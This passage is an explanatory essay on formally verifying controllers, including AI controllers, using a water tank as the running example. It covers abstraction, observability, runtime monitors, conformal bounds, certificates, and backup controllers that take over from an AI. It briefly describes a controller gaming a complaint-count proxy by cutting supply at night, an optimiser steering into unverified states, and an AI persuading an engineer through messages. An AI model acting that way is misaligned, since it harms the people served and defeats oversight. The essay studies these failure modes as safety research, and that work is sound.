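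Arguments about trade deficits show what goes wrong when people skip this step. A country's output, its GDP, is by definition consumption plus investment plus government purchases plus net exports. Take an economy where these are 70, 15, 20 and −5, which makes GDP 100, and let imports fall by 2. The numbers are invented, but all three rows satisfy the identity:

| Why imports fell, and what else changed | Consumption | Net exports | GDP |
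|---|---|---|---|
| Households bought home-made goods instead | 70 | −3 | 102 |
| Households cut back, spending 2 less on imports and 2 less on home-made goods | 66 | −3 | 98 |
| A tariff raised the currency, and exports fell by 2 as well | 70 | −5 | 100 |

Obstfeld (2024), in *Mistaken Identities Make for Bad Trade Policy*, criticises politicians and lobbyists who take the top row for granted. They infer from the identity that a smaller trade deficit means higher output, but this follows only if nothing else changes. In American data the deficit usually shrinks in recessions, as in the middle row. Obstfeld also expects a general tariff to strengthen the currency, which would undo much of the tariff's effect on the trade balance. Obstfeld (2025) allows that trade policy can move the overall balance when it has important effects on the wider economy. The identity is compatible with that too,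 so the disagreement is about economic behaviour.

In economic modelling, a *closure* is the choice of which quantity adjusts when another changes. The Open University's *Macro Closure* gives the example of a government whose revenue equals its spending plus its surplus. If a tax rise brings in more money, the modeller must decide whether spending or the surplus goes up, and this choice can greatly change the results. Laborde Debucquet and Traoré's *Sensitivity of computable general equilibrium models to macroeconomic closure rules* uses models of Nigeria and Tanzania to simulate a halving of import taxes and a 10% rise in farm productivity, running each scenario under about ten closures. Anyone offered a safety claim based on such a model should ask for its results under a similar range of closures.

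One option is to treat behaviour as nondeterministic and require safety in every row. This works if identities and physical limits are enough to keep the outcome acceptable, as they might be for a warehouse that must never hold more than its shelves can carry. They are not enough if the specification is that GDP must not fall. Ammann expects that verification in macroeconomics, epidemiology and climate science may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A proof of consistency helps catch bookkeeping errors in a large model, but it doesn't guarantee outcomes because it cannot show which row will happen.

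### Simplifying without leaving anything out

A detailed model is often too large for a verifier, so engineers replace it with a coarser one. A proof about the coarse model carries over to the detailed model if the coarse one is a sound abstraction of it, as Level 4 requires.

For the tank, an engineer can round the level into bands of 100 m³, each including its lower end. Take the band from 400 to 500 with the pump off. The town draws between 40 and 100 m³, so a tank at 400 ends the hour between 300 and 360, and one just below 500 ends it between about 400 and 460. The next band is therefore 300–400 or 400–500, and the coarse model has to permit both. The same reasoning applies to every band away from the ends of the tank:

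- With the pump off, the level stays in its band or drops one band.
- With the pump on, it stays in its band or rises one band.

In symbols, let F(x) be the set of levels that can follow the level x, let band(x) be the band containing x, and let G be the coarse model's rule for which bands can follow a band. The abstraction is sound if, for every x,

band(F(x)) ⊆ G(band(x)).

Two rules now replace infinitely many possible levels. If the sensor is accurate, the pump is off only at 400 m³ or above, so the level can fall no further than the 300–400 band. The pump runs in that band, so the level cannot drop to the next one. Every move the real tank makes has a counterpart in the coarse model, so the real tank never goes below 300 m³ either.

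The coarse model also allows things that never happen. With the pump off, it lets the water level stay in the 400–500 band for ever, whereas the real tank loses at least 40 m³ an hour, so its level leaves the band within three hours. These extra possibilities cannot invalidate a proof that something bad never happens, but they can prevent a proof that something good eventually happens, such as the pump starting.

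Very wide bands are too coarse even for proving safety. With bands of 300 m³, a tank in the 300–600 band with its pump off might drop into the 0–300 band, which includes levels below the reserve, so the proof fails even though the tank is safe. Recording only the most likely next band is a more dangerous mistake. It makes the model simpler and the proof shorter, but the proof no longer covers everything the real tank can do.

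A coarse model is also sound only relative to the detailed model it abstracts. This one is a sound abstraction of the tank equation, but that equation omits the 50 m³ leak. With the leak, a tank at 400 can drop to 250, two bands down, and the coarse model doesn't include that step.

### Building a whole from checked parts

A town's water supply may be too large to check all at once, even in bands. Engineers can check each part separately and then check the connections. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, a method due to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli, each part has an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs.

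Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, work out a general mathematics for this with funding from ARIA. In the simplest case a part has a state s, receives an input i, moves to a new state u(s, i) and shows an output v(s). Write φ for "this state is safe", α for the assumption and γ for the guarantee. The part earns its certificate if

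φ(s) and α(i) ⇒ φ(u(s, i)), and φ(s) ⇒ γ(v(s)).

In words, a part that is safe now and receives an acceptable input is still safe one step later, and a safe part gives an acceptable output. To join certified parts, an engineer doesn't have to re-examine their internals, but must show that their guarantees, together with what the whole system assumes about its surroundings, imply each part's assumption. The parts' guarantees must also imply whatever the whole system guarantees.

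The proof that the tank's reserve is safe assumes that the pumping station delivers at least 100 m³ an hour when switched on. A station that guarantees 100 to 120 satisfies this. If the company buys a new pump, it has to recheck the station and the connection, but not the tank.

The method allows parts to depend on each other in a circle. For example, the pump may need electricity from a power station that needs the tank's water for cooling. If both are safe at the start, each keeps the other safe for the next step, and this continues indefinitely. The certificate does not show that they could restart after both had stopped.

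A missing connection is as harmful as a missing term. Suppose two tanks are each modelled with a supply of 100 m³ an hour, but both draw on one main that carries only 180. The conflict shows up if the diagram includes the shared main, but a diagram that gives each tank its own supply passes every check, even though one of the tanks may run low.

Capucci and Myers extend the method to systems that change continuously, using a Lyapunov function as the certificate. This is a quantity that shrinks as a system settles, such as the energy of a pendulum slowing down. They also prove a rule that carries a certificate from a coarse model to the detailed one it simulates, so engineers could abstract the parts first and join them afterwards. The work is theoretical, and practical tools are still to come. *Compositional Program Verification with Polynomial Functors in Dependent Type Theory* (2026) does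 something similar for programs and sets out the general structure that any such method needs. *Compositional System Dynamics* (2025) describes an existing software package, StockFlow.jl, for building large stock-and-flow models from smaller diagrams, but without certificates. The package helps people assemble and inspect a model, but assembling it correctly doesn't fix bad fitted relations.

Dalrymple and colleagues hope that composition will make Level 4 models feasible, by nesting approximate models in one another as scientists do with models of fluids, molecules and atoms. Composition may well solve the problem of size, but it does much less to reduce uncertainty, because joining parts removes only the assumptions that another part guarantees. The others stay on the assumption list, and the probabilities that they are false still add up.

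### How far ahead anyone can predict

Correct laws may still give useless predictions. In a *chaotic* system, small errors in the starting state grow exponentially. If an error E₀ doubles every d days, it reaches E₀ × 2^(t/d) after t days. The longest useful forecast is then

T = d × log₂(tolerable error ÷ starting error).

Suppose the starting error is 1%, it doubles every two days, and 32% is tolerable. Five doublings take 1% to 32%, so the horizon is 10 days. Measuring ten times better adds only 2 × log₂ 10, or 6.6 days. If errors merely accumulated, growing every two days by the amount they started with, better instruments would help far more:

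| Starting error | Horizon if the error doubles every two days | Horizon if it grows by its starting amount every two days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 days | 62 days |
| 0.1% | 16.6 days | 638 days |
| 0.01% | 23.3 days | 6,398 days |

ARIA asked for areas that are "predictable in principle" because a research programme cannot buy its way out of the middle column.

Weather is the best-studied case. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the traditional forecasting limit of about two weeks to a 1966 report, which found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. A 2019 study it cites estimated that starting errors ten times smaller would extend useful mid-latitude forecasts to about 15 days.

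Vonich and Hakim challenge that limit. They took GraphCast, a machine-learned weather model, and 732 starting times in 2020, and adjusted each starting state to bring the forecast closer to the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and some skill lasted beyond 30 days. But the adjustments relied on the later weather, and nobody yet knows how to find such starting states in real time. A guarantee can only use what the operator can know beforehand, so the practical limit still applies for now.

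When they gave the same starting states to another model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at only 21%, on day four. Many of the adjustments had evidently been compensating for GraphCast's faults. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) also adjusted the model. Changing the starting state alone, the model alone, or both gave similar improvements. When they then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts, the gap between the models' average improvements shrank from 64% to 10%.

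In any domain, a model with fitted relations can match its records because two errors cancel. If the tank's level shows a loss of 150 m³ in an hour with the pump off, a demand of 150 m³ explains the reading as well as a demand of 100 m³ and a leak of 50 m³. A good fit to the level therefore cannot confirm the equation without independent evidence, such as a second model built differently or a separate meter on the town's supply.

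Some guarantees hold even for chaotic systems. A double pendulum, in which one rod swings from the end of another, soon becomes unpredictable, but its tip can never be further from the pivot than the two rods' combined length. A fence outside that circle keeps people safe as long as the rods and the pivot hold. Nobody can predict when each household will run a bath, but the size of the pipes limits how much water they can all draw together. Whether a guarantee is possible therefore depends on whether the specification concerns the chaotic detail or a quantity with a known limit. A limit fitted to past data is less reliable than one that follows from geometry, as the pendulum's does, because conditions can change. For example, a changing climate could bring more snow next winter than a limit based on past winters allows.

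A controller that measures often also doesn't need to predict as far ahead. If errors double every two days, a 1% error grows to only about 1.4% in a day, so a controller that takes a new reading every day may be able to control a chaotic system. Its predictions need to be accurate from each measurement until the last moment when a correction would still work. If nobody can change a plan once it has started, the predictions need to be accurate for the whole length of the plan.

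### What physics leaves to measurement

Physics alone is not enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, so Dalrymple and colleagues propose inferring the missing facts about human cells from data and treating the remaining uncertainty conservatively.

That inference usually yields a fitted relation, such as a safe dose estimated from cell cultures, animals or a few hundred volunteers. A controller at a chemical plant may have exact mass and energy balances and a valid proof that a by-product stays below 5 milligrams per litre of waste water. But the claim that water with that concentration is safe to drink rests on a separate estimate, and if that estimate is wrong, the proof does not protect the people downstream.

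## Checking what can be measured

A controller can't use even an exact equation for the tank's next level if it doesn't know the present level. The *state* of a system is whatever someone must know now to predict what the specification covers. A state is measurable if the controller can sense each of these quantities, or work it out from what it senses, soon enough to act and with a known limit on the error. The 1,000 m³ tank qualifies because its gauge gives the volume every hour, and the proof works if the gauge is never wrong by more than 100 m³. Without a limit on the error, a reading wouldn't establish a range for the present volume, which the proof needs as its starting point.

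### Working out what no instrument shows

Two readings of the volume an hour apart, together with the metered flows, show how much water went missing in between, even if nobody has found the leak. Control engineers call a system *observable* if its measurements over some period, together with its known inputs, determine its starting state uniquely. Rudolf Kálmán introduced the idea in 1960, and the standard test for it is named after him.

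The test applies to linear systems. Leaving out the known inputs, whose effect is easy to subtract, such a system has the form

x(k+1) = A x(k), y(k) = C x(k),

where x lists the n state variables, A describes how they change in one step, and y is the measurement. Stack the rows C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ into one matrix, O. The system is observable exactly when O has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are independent.

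For a tank with a steady leak, the state variables are the volume and the hourly leak. Each hour the volume falls by the leak, and the leak stays the same. Writing matrices row by row, with semicolons between the rows:

A = [1, −1; 0, 1], C = [1, 0], O = [1, 0; 1, −1].

The top row of O represents the first reading, which equals the volume, and the bottom row represents the next reading, which equals the volume minus the leak. These rows are independent, so the rank is 2 and the leak is observable.

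Suppose the tank is sound but its gauge has a constant error. The state variables are the volume and the gauge error, neither changes by itself, and the reading is their sum. Then C = [1, 1] and O = [1, 1; 1, 1], which has rank 1. The operator cannot separate the volume from the error, however many readings they collect. A gauge that has always read 150 m³ too low will agree with the flow meters until the tank overflows, so somebody has to check it against a dipstick to find the error.

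The timing of measurements also affects what can be learned from them. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* gives the example of a particle that swings regularly back and forth while an instrument records its position but not its speed. If a full swing takes two seconds, the speed can be calculated from positions recorded half a second apart, but not from positions recorded one second apart, because after half a swing the particle is always at the mirror image of its starting position, however fast it was moving. Sampling more than twice per full swing always avoids this problem.

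The quantities in a guarantee's claim, and whatever is needed to predict them, must be observable, but the rest of the state need not be. If one meter measures the combined contents of two tanks, nobody can tell how much is in each, but a claim about the total may still be provable.

The rank test also ignores measurement error. If each reading is accurate to within 50 m³, two readings an hour apart give the leak rate only to within 100 m³ an hour, so a leak of 50 m³ an hour could go unnoticed. Readings ten hours apart would reduce the error to 10 m³ an hour, but the reserve may run out before the second reading.

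### Combining readings that disagree

Engineers often install more meters than they need and use the extra readings to catch mistakes. Suppose a water main splits into two branches, with a meter on each of the three pipes. The main meter reads 106 m³ an hour, and the branch meters read 60 and 40. These readings cannot all be right, because the flow in the main must equal the sum of the flows in the branches.

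*Weighted least squares* estimates the state x by minimising

J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² ÷ σᵢ²,

where zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) is what that meter would read if the state were x, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. A meter with twice the typical error therefore counts for a quarter as much. If σ is 4 for the main meter and 2 for each branch meter, the best estimate is 102 in the main and 61 and 41 in the branches. The differences between readings and estimates, called *residuals*, are 4, −1 and −1, which makes J equal to 1.5.

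In this example, if the errors are independent and normally distributed, J exceeds 3.84 only one time in twenty, so a value of 1.5 is unremarkable. If the first branch meter sticks at 48 instead of reading 60, J rises to 13.5, and the operator knows something is wrong. With only one surplus meter, the operator can't tell which of the three is faulty.

A threshold of 3.84 would also cause more than one false alarm a day if the operator ran the test every hour. Limiting false alarms to about one a year requires a threshold of about 15, which is too high for the test to detect the stuck meter.

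The test has a more serious weakness when errors agree with one another. Suppose that the branch meter reads 12 too low and the main meter does too. The readings are now 94, 48 and 40, the residuals are again 4, −1 and −1, and J is again 1.5. In general, if the readings are z = Hx + e, where H turns states into readings and e is ordinary error, then adding errors of the form Hc gives

z + Hc = H(x + c) + e.

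The estimate shifts by c but the residuals don't change, because the faulty readings are exactly what working meters would show if the system were in a different state. Such errors can come from a shared calibration mistake, a bracket that holds several sensors, or an attacker who knows the equations. The assumption that meters don't fail from a common cause therefore has to stay on the list of assumptions, even when the residuals are small.

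### Using the bookkeeping as an alarm

The tank's identity can serve as a runtime monitor. Every hour, a simple program takes an earlier gauge reading, adds the metered inflow, subtracts the metered outflow and compares the result with the present reading. If the flow meters are exact and the gauge is accurate to within 50 m³, working equipment can still produce a mismatch of up to 100 m³, because the earlier reading could be 50 m³ too high and the present one 50 m³ too low. The alarm should therefore sound only when the mismatch exceeds 100 m³.

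In both of the following faults, the town draws its maximum of 100 m³ an hour. In the first, the gauge sticks at 500 while the pump is off. The second is the 50 m³ leak, which bypasses the meters.

| Fault | Time | Volume by bookkeeping | Gauge reading | Mismatch | True volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck gauge | Start | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| | 1 hour | 400 | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| | 2 hours | 300 | 500 | 200 (alarm) | 300 |
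| Leak | Start | 400 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| | 1 hour | 300 | 250 | 50 | 250 |
| | 2 hours | 320 | 220 | 100 | 220 |
| | 3 hours | 340 | 190 | 150 (alarm) | 190 |

The alarm detects the stuck gauge when 300 m³ is left, so the operator has an hour to start the pump by hand before the volume falls below the 200 m³ reserve. Even if the gauge was reading 50 m³ too high when it stuck, 250 m³ would remain. With the leak, the volume falls below the reserve 40 minutes into the third hour, and the alarm sounds 20 minutes later. The gauge happens to be exact in this case, but the alarm must also work when it isn't.

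Whether the alarm comes in time depends on the size of the leak:

| Leak (m³ an hour) | Alarm after | Volume at the alarm | Reserve breached after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 hours | 240 | 8 hours |
| 40 | 3 hours | 220 | 4 hours |
| 50 | 3 hours | 190 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours | 120 | 1 hour |

A bigger leak is easier to detect, but it also drains the tank faster, which matters more here. The monitor protects the reserve only if detecting a fault and responding to it take less time in total than the fault takes to do harm. Checking the gauge every minute would raise the alarm for the 50 m³ leak earlier, just after the second hour, leaving a little under 40 minutes to isolate the pipe. A gauge accurate to 20 m³ would allow an alarm threshold of 40 m³, which would detect the leak after one hour, with 250 m³ left. Lowering the threshold without improving the gauge would also help,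 but it would cause more false alarms.

In their sketch of a guaranteed-safe self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues want the monitors to "predictively take backup action" if an assumption fails, because a car that waits for proof of the failure may already be in a collision. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 similarly calls for developers to define the conditions a system is meant for, detect when it has left them and trigger a safe fallback. But *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed AI agents in power systems, autonomous vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks, and found formal verification and runtime monitoring poorly integrated in all four.

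### Data that exist but do not help

A domain can produce a lot of data and still fail the measurement check because the data arrive late. If the tank's hourly reading takes an hour to reach the controller, the town can draw another 100 m³ before the controller reacts, so the guaranteed minimum falls from 300 − b to 200 − b, where b is the gauge's largest error. The reserve is then safe only if the gauge has no error. Prompt flow meters would solve this, because the controller could use their readings and the identity to update the old tank reading. In a domain without such an identity, the delay uses up the safety margin.

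Sometimes a quantity is measured promptly and accurately, but by another party that doesn't share the data. A factory may record its water use every minute while the water company sees only a quarterly bill. The company's controller then has to allow for the factory's demand being anywhere in its assumed range. A contract to share the data would help, but the assumption list would then have to include the chance that the feed stops or that the factory misreports. Shops face the same problem with their suppliers' stock, and grid operators with equipment behind customers' meters.

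Other data measure a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the one that matters. The tank's pressure reading is a proxy for volume, and a physical law connects the two, but the link between a proxy and what it stands for is often much looser. A water company might judge whether homes have enough water by counting complaints, which works tolerably while shortages occur at all hours. A controller that minimises complaints could learn to cut the supply at three in the morning, when few people would notice and complain. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about proxies for harm, which may match people's judgements well in normal situations but stop matching them once a system optimises for the proxy.

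### When a neural network reads the instrument

Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, produce more data than any gauge, but a neural network usually has to extract the distance or level that a controller needs. Such a network may be accurate on average but badly wrong on a particular image, and no known physical law limits its error.

One common remedy is *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one. Suppose a camera photographs a scale painted inside the tank, and a network reads the level from the photographs. An engineer records the network's worst error on each of 99 days. If the hundredth day is like the others, its worst error is equally likely to take any of the hundred places when all the errors are ranked by size. There is therefore at least a 95% chance that it will be no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error.

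The method can be used without knowing how the network works or what distribution the errors follow, but the new day must be *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that shuffling all the days would not change their joint probabilities. If algae grow over the scale, or a new controller keeps the tank at levels the camera rarely saw before, the bound may no longer hold. Higher confidence also requires more data. A finite bound needs at least 19 recorded days at 95% confidence and at least 9,999 at 99.99%.

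In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) combine such bounds with a proof. They assume that the equations of motion are known and treat the network's output as the true value plus an error. Because the network may be more accurate in some states than others, they divide the state space into regions and compute a conformal bound for each, using the largest error in that region from each recorded run. The failure probabilities allowed for the regions add up to 5%, so by the union bound, the chance that any of the bounds fails is at most 5%. A verifier then computes every state the system can reach if the errors stay within their bounds.

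They tried this on Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images. They used half of 4,000 runs, each 90 steps long, to choose the regions and set the bounds, and the other half to test them. The bounds held at every step in 94.7% to 96.1% of the test runs, depending on the number of regions, which is consistent with the 95% target given chance variation. With seven regions, the computed set of reachable states was about a fifth smaller than with the best competing method, which varies its bounds by time instead of place, but verification took about five times as long. They also verified, with most versions of the method, that a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers by lidar would stay about 20 cm from the walls, assuming its tyres never slip.

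The network had not trained on blurred images, so the experiment shows that the method can give valid bounds for a network in unfamiliar conditions. But the calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs. Conditions that change after calibration would break exchangeability, and a change of controller could too. The allowed failure rate of 5% per run is also high. Over 20 independent runs, the chance that every bound holds could be as low as 36%.

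Another approach is to model the camera. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trained a small network to generate the image a camera would take at a given distance and speed, under any lighting and weather within set ranges. This model of the sensor is nondeterministic because the verifier must consider every condition in those ranges. The task was emergency braking before a stationary obstacle, starting from up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres a second. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

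| Image model | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, from earlier work | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 GPU-hours |
| Colour, their own | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 GPU-hours |

The best earlier method left 3,868 of the greyscale cells undecided. Most of the unsafe cells are little evidence against the controller, because no controller could avoid the obstacle from nearly a third of the starting states. That fraction comes from calculating the stopping distance at every speed under the model's maximum braking. At 30 metres a second, for example, a car needs about 57 metres to stop.

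These proofs cover a braking system that receives images generated by a network. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their image model on frames from a driving simulator, and they state that no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera. Their colour results also use a simpler perception network than the one in the original benchmark. When they tried the original, larger type, it was more accurate, with an average distance error of 17 cm instead of 38 cm, but harder to verify. The verifier proved only 10 cells safe in about ten GPU-hours, compared with 120 for the simpler network.

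Some robot tasks, such as handling a rope, have no convenient state variables. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) have the robot plan in a learned representation of its camera images, with conformal bounds on the prediction error. A second network, also conformally calibrated, checks whether a predicted state is safe, and the plan must stay in the region where calibration data exist. They tested the method in simulation on three tasks, each with 35 random starts and goals: keeping an arm's joint within an angle limit, carrying a cube below a set height, and moving a rope around an obstacle. The robot stayed safe in 100%, 94.29% and 100% of the trials, respectively. Without the margins for prediction error, the safety rate for the cube task was at most 31%.

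The margins clearly help, but 35 trials without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as about 8%. The theorem behind the method assumes that errors during operation are exchangeable with the calibration errors. Nath and colleagues sensibly support this assumption by calibrating on varied, randomised runs, but the planner chooses its own actions, and there is no proof that those actions will produce the same mix of errors.

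Runtime monitoring is harder here too. The tank's monitor compares two volumes, but a system that acts on learned representations may have no such measurements to compare. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes a way to specify and monitor the behaviour of such systems. If the monitor uses the same representation as the controller, one perception error could cause errors in both.

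An independent instrument is often the better answer. A float switch that starts the pump whenever the tank drops to 300 m³ would protect the reserve however badly the camera misread the scale, as long as the switch works and the pump can keep up with demand. Many domains have no such instrument, so their guarantees can be no stronger than the bound on the network's error.

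## Checking the actions: bounds, size and a safe way to stop

A verifier must show that no action the controller might take, in any state the system might be in, leads to an unacceptable outcome. If the controller follows a simple known rule, the verifier only has to check the actions that rule produces. But if the controller is an AI whose choices nobody can predict, the verifier must check every action available to it. The 1,000 m³ tank is easy to verify partly because its pump has only two settings. A pump with 50 speeds would give the verifier 50 cases to check at every water level, and if the controller could also send messages to the town's residents, nobody could list all the cases.

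### Covering every future at once

The *reachable set* contains every state the system can get to from its permitted starting states. The tank's proof showed that, with an exact gauge, one hour widens the starting range of 400–800 m³ to 300–880 m³. The second hour adds no new levels, because the pump always runs below 400 and never runs above 800. The reachable set has stopped growing, so the calculation for one hour covers every later hour.

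An *invariant* is a set of states that the system cannot leave once it is inside. The range from 300 to 880 m³ is an invariant, and so is the range from 250 to 950 m³, although the tank's volume never gets near the ends of the wider range. Either works for a proof, which needs only three checks: the system starts inside the set, no single step leads out of it, and it contains no unsafe state. The verifier also doesn't have to examine sequences of actions. Two pump settings allow nearly 17 million schedules for a single day, but the single-step check covers every schedule that obeys the two pump rules.

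With many variables, the edge of an invariant may be a complicated surface, and a *barrier function* is a convenient way to describe it. This is a function B of the state x such that

- B(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state,
- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state, and
- if B(x) ≤ 0 now, then B is still at most 0 after the next step, whatever the disturbance.

For the tank's reserve of 200 m³, B = 300 − volume works. B starts at −100 or less, and the pump rule keeps it from rising above 0. It would exceed 100 only if the volume fell below the reserve.

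A *control barrier function* requires only that, in each safe state, at least one available action keeps the system safe. An AI can then choose freely among such actions, while a small program blocks the others. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes the method's use on a fighter jet, the VISTA F-16.

### When the disturbances are random

A random disturbance may occasionally be so large that no controller can keep the system safe, in which case no barrier function exists. A *supermartingale certificate*, a function of the state whose expected value does not rise as the system runs, can instead give a probability that the system stays safe.

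Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, use one for systems that must reach a goal without entering an unsafe state on the way. Their function V is never negative. It is at most 1 in every starting state and at least β in every unsafe state, and its expected value falls at every moment until the system reaches one or the other. The probability of reaching the goal safely is then at least

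1 − 1/β.

If β is 20, for example, the guarantee is 95%. The average of V over many runs starts at no more than 1 and cannot rise. V is at least 20 in each run that ends in an unsafe state, so at most one run in 20 can end that way.

The expected fall depends on the world model. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot moving towards a target. Each step takes it 1 cm forward with probability 3/4 and 1 cm back with probability 1/4. Its distance from the target falls by half a centimetre per step on average, which proves that it will eventually arrive. If the real ground has a slope where the robot slips back more often than it advances, the average distance rises there and the proof no longer applies. The paper's monitor checks for this while the robot operates, and the user sets a limit on the probability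 that it will ever raise a false alarm.

### How the cost grows

The most direct way to check a system with continuous variables is to divide each variable's range into cells and check every combination. With ten cells per variable, n variables give 10ⁿ combinations.

| State variables | Cells | Time at a million cells a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | A thousandth of a second |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1 second |
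| 10 | 10¹⁰ | Nearly 3 hours |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | About 3 million years |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more variables in the same time. Halving the width of the cells to gain precision doubles the work with one variable, but multiplies it by about a million with 20. The verifier also has to repeat the check for each action the controller might take.

Certificates avoid the need for the grid. As Abate (2025) explains in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, a certificate is a function that proves a property of the original system, so nobody has to build a finite copy of it first. Engineers used to design these functions by hand, often from the physics of energy, but they can now train a neural network to be one. The network learns from a sample of states, and a solver then searches for states where the certificate's conditions fail.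 Any state it finds is used in the next round of training, and the process ends when the solver proves that no such state exists.

This final check still has to cover the whole region, because a network that passes at a million sampled states may fail between them. Many solvers use *branch and bound*, which *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes. The solver calculates limits on the function's values over a region. If these are too loose to show whether the region passes, it splits the region into smaller cells and tries again, until it has certified every cell or found a counterexample. It can therefore use large cells where the answer is clear and small ones only where it is close.

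Ammann expects certificates to suit AI systems well, because checking a certificate takes far less work than finding one. The AI can do the searching, and people need to trust only the checker. But *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) proves that checking a common type of neural certificate is co-NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

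This type of network consists of flat pieces, so their own tool checks each piece separately. The certificates are Lyapunov functions, which show that a system settles. Kong and colleagues divide the state space into adjustable cells and train the certificate until it satisfies the conditions in every cell. They aimed for a 95% guarantee on a standard random process, to which they could add variables without changing its form.

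| Work | System | State variables | Pieces or cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Pendulum with a neural controller | 2 | 37 | 11 seconds |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Two-jointed robot arm with a neural controller | 4 | 3,010 | 53 minutes |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Epidemic spreading among nine places | 9 | 184 | 17 seconds |
| Kong and colleagues | Random process | 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
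| Kong and colleagues | Random process | 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| Kong and colleagues | Random process | 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| Kong and colleagues | Random process | 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

Difficulty depends on more than the number of variables. The robot arm took nearly 200 times as long as the epidemic, with fewer than half the variables, because its equations are more complicated and include a neural controller. Kong and colleagues needed about 23 hours to train a controller and certificate together for a simplified model of a NASA tilt-rotor aircraft, even though it had only three variables.

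Methods that handle many more variables give up part of the guarantee. Kong and colleagues checked a ten-variable system in about a minute and a half by testing a million random states. This showed, with very high confidence, that the conditions hold everywhere except perhaps in about 0.013% of the state space. Nobody knows where that remainder is, and the 1 − 1/β bound holds only if the conditions hold there too. Random sampling would rarely find such a small region, but a capable optimiser might steer the system into it. *SCORE* (2026) used a statistical method on a system of 500 variables, although that system was linear, which is the easiest kind to analyse. Neural certificates checked by logic solvers handled at most two variables in the ten minutes allowed.

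Verification methods are improving quickly, so any list of the sizes they can handle will soon be out of date. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) verified larger networks than the best solver-based methods could. Verification still gets harder as systems grow, though. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports a much faster checker, tested on six systems, but notes that formal verification may become intractable for systems such as large networks. Someone assessing a domain should therefore count the variables the specification depends on, and ask whether the rest can be soundly left out or checked as separate parts.

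### What "bounded" can hide

People often call a controller's actions bounded when they mean only that each one comes from a short list. Each switch on a panel of 1,000 on-off switches has two positions, but the panel has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 10³⁰¹. If the switches control 1,000 unconnected lamps, the verifier can check each lamp separately, for a total of 2,000 cases. If they control valves on connected pipes, the effect of opening one valve depends on the others, and the verifier needs a certificate that covers the combinations or a rule that reduces them. For example, letting the controller move only one switch at a time would leave 1,001 choices at each step, including doing nothing, but the controller would respond more slowly.

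Even a single action from a short list may have consequences that nobody can bound. The pump's effects stay inside the tank and its pipes, where conservation of water limits them. A purchase order for 100 boxes is just as simple to write, but it may lead the supplier to short-change another customer, hire a lorry or raise the price. The effects of a message are even harder to predict. If an AI can write to a maintenance engineer, its action space in effect includes whatever it can persuade the engineer to do. Al-Refai and colleagues similarly argue that the effects of AI agents' actions in infrastructure can spread through physical equipment, computer systems and organisations.

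The same action, such as placing an order, can have bounded consequences under one specification and unbounded consequences under another. A shop that wants its ordering system never to commit more than £10,000 a day can prove that it won't by adding up the orders before they go out. A hospital that wants never to run out of a drug needs a model of what happens after the order reaches the supplier.

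### Whether the system can stop safely

Cutting the power to a warehouse robot's wheels usually leaves it in a safe state, but many systems have no safe "off". An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and shutting down a power grid causes the blackout that its controller is meant to prevent. The tank has no safe "off" either. At 400 m³ with the pump off, it can fall to its reserve in two hours, and at 800 m³ with the pump on and little demand, it can overflow in two and a half. Its fallback therefore has to be another controller, in this case the original pump rule.

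Stopping also does nothing about actions already under way. A shop can switch off its ordering system, but the lorries will still arrive.

For systems that must keep running, engineers combine a main controller, which may be an opaque AI, with a runtime check and a simpler backup controller. Before each action, the check determines whether the backup could still keep the system safe afterwards. If not, the backup takes over. Ammann proposes certifying the three together. This matters because two controllers that are each safe alone can cause problems when control passes back and forth between them.

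The check has to act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose the AI may leave the pump off for another hour only if the gauge reads at least T. If the gauge can read b too high and the town can draw 100 m³ before the next reading, the tank may be down to T − b − 100 by then. Keeping the 200 m³ reserve therefore requires

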